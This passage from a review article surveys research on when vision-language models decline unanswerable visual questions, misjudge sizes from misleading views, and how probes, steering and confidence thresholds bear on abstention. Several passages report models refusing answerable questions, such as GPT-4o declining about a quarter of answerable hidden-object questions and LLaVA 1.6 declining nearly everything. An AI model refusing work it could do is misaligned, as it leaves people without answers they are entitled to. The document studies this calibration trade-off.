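All 16 scores rise, and the best goes from 0.292 to 0.568. The large models' accuracy hardly changes, so they aren't just declining more questions of every kind. The three lowest-scoring models, all small and open, gain much less, and Gemma also declines a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Permission to decline helps most when the video obviously leaves out the outcome. In the earlier version of the benchmark, two balls roll into a tunnel and the model has to say which comes out first. On average, models declined this question 41% of the time by default and 81% with permission. But they declined to count balls in a cut-off pachinko video only 1.3% of the time by default and 6.6% with permission. This may be because the answer is a small whole number, which can seem easy to read off the video even when the balls haven't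 landed yet.

Newer models also decline more unanswerable questions about real videos when the prompt allows them to. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 1,721 questions about 598 natural videos of household activities and daily tasks. When asked only for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 48% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 39%. When the prompt allowed an answer, a hedged guess or a refusal, these rates rose to 78% and 86%, and both models still declined fewer than 1% of the answerable questions.

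Zhang and colleagues also include questions with partial evidence, which TRAPSBench leaves out. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work will follow. The finished floor is a good clue but not proof, so the right reply is a hedged guess. With all three kinds of reply allowed, GPT-6.1 Terra made an appropriate guess on 50% of such questions and refused to answer 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash guessed appropriately on 24% and refused 35%. Models that correctly decline to answer when there is no evidence may still ignore partial evidence.

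Some models decline almost every question when they are allowed to abstain. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA 1.6, an older model, on questions about still images. Adding an instruction to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 33% to 94%, but lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%.

### Absurd questions and missing outcomes

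Pramono and colleagues report that models notice an impossibility in the text about four times as often as they notice missing visual evidence. This figure is the median across the 16 models with the default prompt, again in the earlier version of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, declined 58% of the absurd questions but only 10% of the questions about cut videos.

The factor of four combines two different comparisons. The median gap is seven- to eightfold between absurd questions and cut videos, but about twofold between questions about unobservable details and videos with a wall, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates are 18% and 13%. A model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without looking at the video, but it has to consider what the video shows to reject a question about an unobservable detail. Much of the gap may therefore come from how obvious the impossibility is.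 A test that separated this effect from the difference between text and vision would need impossible questions and missing visual information that people find equally obvious.

### Reasoning helps Gemini Flash and hurts Qwen

Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models declined unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% with reasoning switched on and 34% with it off, while the large Qwen3-VL declined 29% in its reasoning version and 38% in its ordinary one. GPT-5 declined 12% without reasoning, 9% at medium effort, 10% at high effort and 18% in the Pro version. *AbstentionBench* (2025), from which Pramono and colleagues adapted their method for judging abstention, had already found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable text questions.

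Pramono and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify about 100 made-up answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% contained at least one invented observation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object hitting the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back, although the object's movement was completely hidden. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity both to notice that it never saw an object's path and to invent one.

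Qwen's reasoning expressed doubt in 24% of these samples and Gemini Flash's in 20%, and both models answered anyway. Pramono and colleagues infer that Qwen overrides its doubts more often. The samples alone can't show this because they include only failures, which leaves out any case where Gemini doubted an answer and then declined to give it. The difference in how often each model's two versions abstain is better evidence.

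### Looking for the missing outcome in the activations

These results show what models write, which depends on what the prompt asks for. To find out whether a model distinguishes the two versions internally even when it answers both, Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B:

1. They gave the model every video with its question, 2,808 inputs in total, and recorded its activations at all 37 layers.
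2. On one set of pairs, they trained a probe to tell the unanswerable versions from the answerable ones.
3. They applied this probe, without retraining it, to a different set and used the AUROC to measure how well it ranked unanswerable items above answerable ones.
4. They repeated this for each layer and reported the layer with the highest AUROC.

A probe must be tested on a different kind of pair from the one it was trained on. When tested on the same kind, it reaches a perfect AUROC of 1 from the first layer, but it may have learned only what a wall looks like. Pramono and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from that result.

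A probe could also succeed by detecting that the model is about to decline. To rule this out, they repeated the experiment using only unanswerable items for which the model had made up an answer, each paired with its answerable version. These are five of the 12 transfers:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, all items | AUROC, made-up answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | Absurd questions | 0.91 | 0.87 |
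| Cuts | Walls | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Walls | Cuts | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Unobservable details | Cuts | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Absurd questions | Unobservable details | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The restriction makes little difference for most transfers in this model, so the probes aren't just detecting upcoming refusals. But the strength of the transfer varies widely. A probe trained on walls ranks absurd questions well, while one trained on absurd questions is nearly useless for unobservable details, even though the absurd-question and unobservable-detail sets both change only the question.

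Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B show the same mix of strong and weak transfers, but restricting the test to made-up answers matters more for Gemma. When its probe is trained on cut videos and tested on unobservable details, the restriction lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.58. For that transfer, the probe may have mostly detected that the model was going to abstain rather than that evidence was missing.

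### Pushing the activations towards abstaining

Pramono and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it works, to test whether the information the probes found affects the reply. At one layer, they subtracted the average activation for answerable items from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction pointing from "answerable" to "unanswerable". They then added a multiple of this direction while the model processed an answerable item from another set and wrote its reply, and subtracted it for unanswerable items. They used 50 pairs for each combination of sets.

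The table shows how often each model declined before and after steering, averaged over eight combinations:

| Model | Adding, default prompt | Adding, permitted | Subtracting, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the direction has a large effect when the prompt permits abstaining and almost none when it doesn't. Pramono and colleagues compare this to a gate between the model's internal signal and its output. The gate is not a general property of these models, since it is partly open in Gemma with the default prompt and LLaVA doesn't seem to have one.

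Results varied widely between the combinations behind these averages. With permission, the direction from walls raised Qwen's abstention on complete videos of chaotic scenes from 18% to 90%. The direction from cut videos raised abstention on complete videos from the wall set only from 0% to 2%. Pramono and colleagues attribute this difference to walls making it obvious that something is missing, which produces a more general signal than a cut does. But the direction from absurd questions also worked well on the chaotic scenes (96%) and badly on the wall set (4%), so some of the difference must come from the videos on which the model is steered.

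Adding the same direction to every input can make a model decline more often, but it can't by itself make the model decline more accurately. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited photos to remove an essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether the part was visible. Adding one direction increased its "not visible" answers from 37% to 55% on edited photos and from 6% to 13% on originals, but the AUROC of its answer probability stayed at about 0.83.

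### Whether the fault lies in expression

Pramono and colleagues write that the bottleneck is "expressive, not perceptual". One objection is that their default prompt strongly encourages the model to answer. It tells the model that it is part of a robot and that its output guides real-time control, and instructs it to "provide your final answer". A model that complies may still have noticed the wall. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* also found that newer models tend to follow instructions strictly and often hallucinate as a result.

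The transfer and steering results don't rule out this objection, and the gate in Qwen supports it. Still, the robot wording can't be the whole explanation. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, gave models only an ordinary photo and a question. Eight open models declined 11% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three proprietary ones declined 16%. When asked directly whether the question was answerable, the open models recognized 78% of the unanswerable questions and the proprietary ones 95%. They also wrongly rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable questions, respectively. Subtracting wrong rejections from right ones, as PECS does, still shows a large improvement, from 11 to 55 points for the open models and from 14 to 63 for the proprietary ones.

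A more serious objection is that the probes might detect walls and cuts instead of answerability. Transfer largely answers this, because a probe trained on walls also ranks absurd questions correctly, and it can't be detecting a wall there since the video is the same in both versions. Steering is also evidence against the objection. A direction taken from questions about unobservable details raised Qwen's abstention on complete chaotic videos from 18% to 100%. However, Pramono and colleagues computed the steering directions from all items, including those the model would decline, so the directions may partly encode a general tendency to decline. The paper acknowledges a milder form of this possibility, a "generic hedging-style axis".

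Other experiments show how easily a probe can detect something other than what it was meant to. Luo and colleagues trained one to separate their edited photos from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer on. But probing only the part of the image far from the missing piece worked as well as probing the place where it had been, so the probe may be detecting traces of editing. *To See or To Please* (2026) found that probes detect a blank image almost perfectly in nine models, some of which nearly always make up an answer about it. The paper infers only that those models register the missing image, and cautions that they may not use this information when they answer.

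He and Chen avoid most of these cues by using unedited photos and removing questions whose wording gives away whether they are answerable. A probe that saw only the photos was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they found the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions when the model is asked to judge whether a question can be answered. The same direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model was just answering the questions. AI models wrote and checked most of the questions, and a manual audit found 93% of the sampled annotations correct. This is better evidence than TRAPSBench provides that a model can represent missing evidence without mentioning it.

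The third objection is that Pramono and colleagues picked the best of 37 layers for each transfer after seeing the results on the test set. If the activations for absurd and sensible questions form two compact clusters, many arbitrary directions will separate them, and with 37 attempts, one is likely to separate them well and in the right order. One would have to compare the 0.91 with the best score that random directions reach across 37 layers. When Pramono and colleagues used a simpler classifier at a fixed layer, it detected 89% of the unanswerable videos in one wall scenario, but only 7% to 18% in three kinds of cut video. A badly placed threshold may explain some of those misses.

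Steering depends less on this choice, because each model was steered at a single layer for all combinations, though that layer was the model's best. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) avoids the problem by choosing the layer for a text model on validation questions and then keeping it fixed. Hasanov and colleagues did the same when they steered LLaVA 1.6. On one set of visual questions, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. The method worked better when the question didn't fit the image than when the correct option was missing from the list. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on several signals with different sources. The weak transfers in TRAPSBench fit this conclusion well, as do the nearly perpendicular directions for walls and cuts in Qwen.

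The best evidence that models have the information but fail to express it comes from training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B and left its vision encoder unchanged. Appropriate guesses from partial evidence rose from 1.6% to 40.4% without more false refusals, so the vision encoder must already have been passing on many of the clues. Similarly, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped activations between matched images. It found that visual evidence is often present in the middle layers but affects the output only in late layers, where the model tends to favour learned expectations.

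But models also fail at perception. When a model reads dice at close to chance, the error arises before it decides how to reply. Permission to abstain also reveals little hidden ability in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Pramono and colleagues probed most thoroughly. Its PECS rises only from 0.142 to 0.155, and it still declines just 8% of the questions about cut videos. Its activations may separate complete videos from cut ones, but there is little sign that it can use this difference when it answers.

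## Views that make sizes and positions misleading

A small painting near the camera can look larger than a big one across the room, and a model that only looks for missing evidence won't find this problem because both paintings are in view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare this problem with missing evidence in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, using a benchmark called SpatialUncertain. They keep a simulated room fixed and either put an obstacle in front of an object or move the camera so that a comparison of sizes becomes misleading. The simulator records every object's real size and position, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgment. Seven reviewers removed about a third of the generated cases because they were badly rendered or ambiguous.

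### Measuring how hidden or misleading a view is

The visibility ratio is the number of an object's pixels visible with an obstacle in the way, divided by the number visible without it. If a chair covers 20,000 pixels and a cabinet leaves 800 of them visible, the ratio is 0.04. Zhang and colleagues treat an object with a ratio below 0.05 as fully hidden, so the right reply to a question that depends on seeing it is "Cannot determine". For objects with higher ratios, they kept only questions that the reviewers could still answer.

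The projected-size ratio compares how large two objects appear in the image. For an object that faces the camera, apparent width is proportional to real width divided by distance. A painting 60 cm wide and 2 m away gets 60 / 2 = 30, and one 90 cm wide and 4.5 m away gets 90 / 4.5 = 20. The projected-size ratio is 30 / 20 = 1.5, but the ratio of the real widths is 60 / 90 = 0.67. The benchmark contains 627 questions in which apparent and real size conflict, and 718 about clear views. In just over half of the pairs, the two objects are identical and only look different.

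These are the results for all eight models, in percent:

| Model | Hidden objects: answerable, right | Hidden objects: unanswerable, declined | Size conflict: true size | Size conflict: declined | Size conflict: follows appearance | Picks the better view when asked | Answers correctly, or declines and picks the better view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.3 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
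| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 42.0 | 3.8 | 27.1 | 65.6 | 24.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 45.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 55.2 | 20.7 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 8.3 | 29.0 | 0.8 | 65.7 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 35.6 | 39.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 26.6 | 8.9 | 63.5 | 53.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 61.1 | 70.9 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 18.5 | 33.8 |
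| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 68.4 | 50.3 | 24.8 |

### Hidden objects

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are at opposite ends of a trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and getting answerable ones right. GPT-4o declines 63.6% of the unanswerable questions but gets only 43.7% of the answerable ones right. GPT-5-mini gets 66.2% of the answerable ones right but declines only 8.4% of the unanswerable ones, fewer than it would by choosing options at random.

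GPT-4o does respond to missing evidence to some extent, though. Unanswerable questions make up 22% of this test but 42% of the questions it declined. This implies that it declined about 25% of the answerable questions, so refusals account for less than half of its failures on them. Not every model faces the same trade-off, since Gemini 3 Flash beats GPT-5.4 on both measures.

Models did well when Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether an object was visible. But some rarely declined to answer other questions about an object that was almost completely hidden.

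### Misleading sizes

Seven of the eight models follow the misleading appearance in 55% to 68% of the conflicts. They do so more often as the projected-size ratio becomes more extreme, although the real sizes stay the same. GPT-4o follows appearance in only 36% of the conflicts, mostly because it declines to answer another 38%. But the precision of its refusals implies that it also declines about 38% of the clear views. GPT-5.4 declines 17% of the conflicts and, by the same calculation, about 16% of the clear views, so neither model's refusals are a useful sign that a view is misleading.

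Zhang and colleagues report refusals separately here and count them as neither right nor wrong. Nobody can answer a question about a fully hidden object, but a single picture sometimes contains enough clues to correct for distance. Psychologists call the ability to make this correction size constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 155 models averaged 58% on questions that test this ability, and that larger models did better.

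How much a single picture reveals about size depends on how the objects are arranged. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) rendered simple shapes on a flat floor and asked, among other things, whether one object would fit through the gap between two others. A formula that scales widths by how far below the horizon things appear was right in 87% to 97% of the cases where the object looked narrow enough but wasn't. It was right in only 3% to 17% of the cases where the object fit but looked too wide, usually because the gap extended away from the camera and so looked narrower. Refusing to answer is needlessly cautious in the first situation and more reasonable in the second.

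Dan's experiments show that newer models still have this problem. In one scene, a cube spans 132 pixels and a gap spans 60, but the gap is farther away and the cube would fit easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all said that it wouldn't fit, and all changed their answer when they were also given an overhead map. When the widths in the picture were misleading, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 33% of questions about whether an object would fit at low reasoning effort and 57% at high effort. Given the objects' floor coordinates and exact definitions of the spatial relations, all three models got 99% to 100% of all questions right. They can therefore do the geometry but don't reliably recover the layout from the picture. Dan allowed only "True" or "False" as answers, so his results don't show whether the models had doubts.

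Ordinary photographs rarely expose this weakness. In a set of 600 photographs that Dan used to test depth judgments, the object lower in the frame was nearer in 85% of the questions. The three models made 60% to 82% of their errors on the other 15%.

Good results on classic optical illusions are weak evidence that a model can handle misleading views. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested models on 25 newly drawn illusions, including two equal lines with arrowheads that make one look longer to people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. When it was told the truth and then asked how the picture looks, it gave the illusory answer 87% to 89% of the time. Comparing lengths in the image gives the correct answer here because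 the lines really are equal, but the same comparison gives the wrong answer in SpatialUncertain.

### Choosing a better view

A robot or a person with a phone can move the camera, so it would help if a model could request another view. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they showed a model five views and had it choose the best one for judging physical size. GPT-5.4 picked the right view 70.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

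The second test starts with a misleading view, and the model sees the five alternatives only if it declines to answer. It succeeds if it gives the true size immediately, or if it declines and then picks the best view. GPT-5.4 succeeds 28.5% of the time, slightly less than the 30% for random choice.

Worse view selection doesn't explain the drop. In the main test, GPT-5.4 gave the true size in 15.6% of the conflicts and declined to answer in 16.7%, so picking the best view every time it declined would have raised its score to only 32.3%. In most of the other conflicts, it had already given the answer that the misleading view suggested, so it never got to choose a view. More than half of the 28.5% probably comes from correct first answers, so that figure doesn't only measure noticing a bad view.

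Two of the published scores, those of InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, are too low to fit this scoring rule. InternVL3-8B scores 0% on the second test, although its correct first answers alone should give it about 29%. The comparison is more reliable for the proprietary models, whose scores roughly match those expected from their other results.

*Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's estimate of whether a view is sufficient to steer a robot's camera. The camera can then be moved to look into a box when the contents are hidden. But if the model rates a misleading view as sufficient, nothing prompts the system to move the camera.

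### A warning that may not exist

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to test whether the model represents true size when its answers follow appearance. They used 270 conflict views of paintings and other wall objects of unequal size. For each view, they averaged the activations inside each object's outline box and gave the probes both averages and the difference between them. One probe predicted which object looks larger, and another predicted which is actually larger. Apparent size was easy to decode throughout the model, but the true-size probe's accuracy stayed close to 53%, the score from always guessing the more common answer.

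If this result is right, the model's activations contain nothing about the true size that contradicts its answer, so encouraging it to be more open about its doubts would not help. This would differ from the failure in the videos with missing outcomes, where probes found a signal that models often did not report.

But the evidence is limited. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 20% of the clear views right and, judging by the precision of its refusals, declined to answer nearly half of them. It may therefore judge size poorly from any angle. The sample is also small for a probe that reads thousands of numbers per object. A linear probe can also miss information that the model contains. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) found that a linear probe's error in reading depth from Qwen3-VL grew twelvefold between the first layer and the last, but a small neural network could still recover depth from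 the last layer almost as well as from the vision encoder.

Other experiments found clear depth information inside the newer Qwen models. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of two objects was nearer. Nearer objects usually appear lower in a picture, but in these scenes the nearer one was higher. The model answered 42.8% correctly, while a probe on its activations for the two objects was right 99% of the time. Strengthening this depth signal inside the model raised its accuracy to 71.4%. On real photographs where the nearer object was also higher, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 80.6%.

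A model could represent the objects' depth order without working out their sizes. But knowing that one object is much nearer is a good reason to doubt a size comparison based on appearance. Dan adds a caution about such probes. He could also read the objects' positions from the activations of two Qwen3-VL models, but a similar probe that saw only pixel measurements did nearly as well. His result shows that information from the picture reaches the language model, but it doesn't show that the model has turned that information into a correct layout.

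### What changed the answers

Prompting mostly made models more cautious. Zhang and colleagues told them to check for insufficient evidence and potentially misleading viewpoints, and to choose "Cannot determine" if they found either. In the hidden-object tests, this raised GPT-5-mini's correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6 on answerable ones.

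Fine-tuning changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B much more. On new scenes, its correct refusals for hidden objects rose from 69.3% to 94.7%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 53.1% to 74.6%. When apparent size conflicted with true size, the share of its answers that followed appearance fell from 58.6% to zero. It declined to answer 86.2% of these questions and gave the true size in the other 13.8%. With clear views, it answered 79.4% of questions correctly.

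The model had therefore learned to tell misleading views from clear ones with its vision encoder unchanged, so the image features already contained information it could use to give a warning, whether or not they contained the true size. But the model may only have learned to recognize the unusual camera angles in this benchmark. The test was also small, since all the conflict percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 29.

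**Depth information** did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a colour-coded depth map for 209 misleading views. True-size answers rose from 25% to 33%, but answers that followed appearance also rose, from 57% to 65%. When they stated the distances in words, the model mainly became more uncertain. Dan got better results on his fitting questions by supplying distances together with exact pixel measurements. Misleading pictures then lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 17 points instead of 65.

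Adding a second, clearer view of the same two objects worked best. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer answers that matched the objects' apparent sizes, and the share of answers giving the true size rose from 25% to only 51%.

### Tests on real photographs

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the size errors also occur outside the simulator. They collected 35 pairs of real objects from virtual apartment tours and their own photographs, leaving out pairs that looked like matching sets. Each pair appeared in two pictures, with a different object nearer the camera in each, and the models judged each picture separately. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23, always choosing the object that looked larger in the picture. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so the check works without measuring the objects. A user who can take a second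 photo could do the same.

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) describes the Visibility Benchmark, which uses real photographs to test a more basic ability, judging whether something can be seen at all. The benchmark consists of 100 families, each with two photos and two yes/no questions, such as whether the text on a sign is clearly readable. For the second photo, the photographer physically changed one thing, for example by moving an obstacle or stepping closer. The second question asks the opposite of the first. The answer to the first question is no for the first photo, and changing either the photo or the question changes the answer to yes. These three combinations give 300 scored items, and the fourth, with both changes, serves as a check.

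Nine models could answer true, answer false or abstain, and they also stated their confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 0.728 and 0.727, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.678), GPT-5 (0.625) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.570). The best small open model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 0.505. Six of the nine models did better when the question was reworded than when the photo was changed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had judged the original photo and question correctly, it also got 87% of the reworded questions right, but only 66% of the changed photos.

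The overall score is a poor measure of how well a model knows its limits. Most of it comes from a rule that gives a right answer points equal to the model's stated confidence, an abstention 0.25 points and a wrong answer none. Under this rule, a model that answers does best by always claiming 100% confidence. All 300 items also have a definite answer, so abstaining is never the correct reply. GPT-5 abstained 78 times and got 85% of its answers right, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked fourth overall.

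Tripathi's separate measure of discrimination is more informative. A score of 0 means that a model's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37, although only 68% of Claude's answers were right. GPT-4o scored only 0.14, with 83% of its answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.11, so its more confident answers were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right.

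## Choosing which visual questions to answer

When a model's confidence is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, a system can use the answers whose confidence passes a threshold and leave the other questions to a person. **Coverage** is the share of questions that the system answers, and **risk** is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model reads the totals on 100 photographed receipts. Its confidence passes the threshold on 60 of them, and a clerk reads the other 40. If 3 of the model's 60 totals are wrong, coverage is 60 / 100 = 0.60 and risk is 3 / 60 = 0.05. Risk would still be 0.05 if the model could have read most of the clerk's 40 receipts correctly, so a low risk means little without the coverage.

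Coverage and risk usually fall together, so papers often report coverage at a fixed risk, such as the largest share of questions a system can answer with an error rate of at most 5%.

### Setting the threshold from the cost of an error

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer score +1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

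p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than λ / (1 + λ). When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns (λ = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100. With λ = 0 the threshold is zero and guessing is always best, which is why the receipt reader described earlier never lost points by guessing at an unreadable total.

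The same costs give a score for the whole system. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), on text models, uses an equivalent scoring rule, which in this notation gives

average score = coverage × (1 − (1 + λ) × risk)

For the receipts, λ = 10 gives a score of 0.60 × (1 − 11 × 0.05) = 0.27. The score is zero at λ = 19 and negative above that, in which case the clerk should read every receipt. PECS has no parameter for how heavily to penalize an error.

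The rule applies to each answer separately. A batch with an average risk of 5% can still include answers with only a 60% chance of being right. The rule also assumes that p is a true probability. If a signal is badly calibrated but ranks answers well, one can instead try several thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the one that scores best.

### The first results, from 2022

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied this framework to questions about images. Their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, got 70% of the questions right. When it answered only the questions where its answer probability was highest, it could cover just 6.8% of all questions at 1% risk. Adding a selector, a small separate network trained to predict an answer's accuracy from the model's internal representations, raised that coverage to 15.6%, while a perfect selector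 would have reached 66%. At 20% risk, the selector made almost no difference.

With λ = 100, CLIP-ViL averaged −21.6 points per question when it answered everything. With the selector, it scored +0.08 by answering only 11% of the questions. A version of the selector that received only the question could cover 76% of questions at 20% risk, but only 0.02% at 1% risk. Knowing which kinds of question a model usually gets right is therefore nearly enough to meet a loose risk limit, but hardly helps with a strict one.

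CLIP-ViL picked from a fixed list of answers, so each answer had a single probability. Current models write free text, often after long reasoning. Selectors that need token probabilities or activations also can't be used with proprietary models that don't expose them.

### Comparing the signals

A system can apply a threshold to stated confidence, answer probability or **agreement**, which here means the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. It can also use a **self-check**, which shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is

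P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 scores 0.75.

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared these signals on three open models and three sets of about 500 questions each. They turned every signal into a verdict of "confident" or "not confident" and counted how often it matched whether the answer was right. These are averages over the three sets:

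| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 67% | 65% | 75% |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 55% | 68% | 76% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 61% | 40% | 40% |
| Self-check afterwards, in words | 48% | 37% | 33% |
| Stated probability, fitted threshold | 59% | 61% | 67% |

The self-check produced the most overconfidence. On one set, Qwen endorsed a wrong answer in 67% of all cases, compared with 14% when it stated its confidence along with its answer. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence that it can answer.

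However, answer probability and agreement had an advantage because their thresholds were fitted on separate questions with known answers. The last row shows that stated probabilities come much closer with a fitted threshold too. A method can also score well on this measure by distrusting every answer. LLaVA got only about 9% of one set right, so distrusting every answer would have matched about 91% of the time, slightly more often than agreement did (90%).

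A self-check may work better as a graded score than as a one-word answer, but the results vary. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested self-checks on text questions. On one dataset, Qwen-7B's coverage at 10% risk was 46% with self-checks and 1% with average token probability. On another, multiplying the answer's token probabilities worked better than the self-check.

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, found that answer probability and stated confidence often disagree, and fitted a formula that combines the two signals. They then shifted all the estimates so that the average matched the model's accuracy, which improves calibration but not discrimination.

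### Reasoning makes answer probability less informative

Most of these comparisons involve short answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested what happens when a model reasons step by step first. They measured how quickly errors disappear as a system discards its least confident answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. This measure depends little on accuracy. Each cell below gives the score of Qwen3-VL-8B when it answers directly, when the prompt asks it to reason, and for a version of the model trained to reason:

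| Questions | Answer probability | Agreement | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.53 → 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.71 → 0.31 → 0.54 |
| General knowledge about photos | 0.53 → 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.44 → 0.19 |
| University-level problems | 0.45 → 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.11 → 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.41 → 0.11 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.43 → 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.35 → 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.47 → 0.56 → 0.29 |

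On all four sets, reasoning makes answer probability a less reliable sign that the answer is correct, even where it makes the answers more accurate. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the model writes. Once the model has written "so the total is $47.60" in its reasoning, it only has to repeat the amount in its final answer, so the probability of that answer is close to 100% however blurred the digit was.

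To test this explanation, they took 3,900 responses whose reasoning already contained the final answer, masked every mention of that answer in the reasoning, and recomputed its probability. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 that the model gets without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning isn't the cause.

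Welch and colleagues conclude that agreement among a model's answers still works when the model reasons, and often improves. This holds on three of the four sets, but on pet breeds the score for agreement fell by half. That is a poor sign for perception, because the pet breeds set depends most on recognizing what is in the picture. The self-check mostly held up when the prompt asked for reasoning, again except on pet breeds, but it got worse on all four sets in the model trained to reason. Agreement also requires several full answers per question and misses errors that repeat.

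### Checking the evidence behind an answer

Another approach judges the evidence a model offers. In *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), the answering model zooms in on part of the image and returns that crop with its reasoning and answer. A separate 4-billion-parameter model then scores whether the answer is correct, whether the crop contains the relevant detail, and whether the answer fits the crop. The confidence is the sum of these three scores, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a model zoomed in on the tax line of a receipt and reported a total, the score for containing the relevant detail should be low.

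Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained this selector on answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner. A crop counted as good if it contained at least 75% of the area that people had marked as relevant. Another AI model labelled whether answers fit their crops, and people agreed with its labels in 92% of 200 samples. The selector then judged answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro without further training. The table compares its coverage with that of a selector trained only to predict correctness, which saw the same crops:

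| Test | Risk limit | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details) | 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large photos) | 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (tables, aerial views and others) | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
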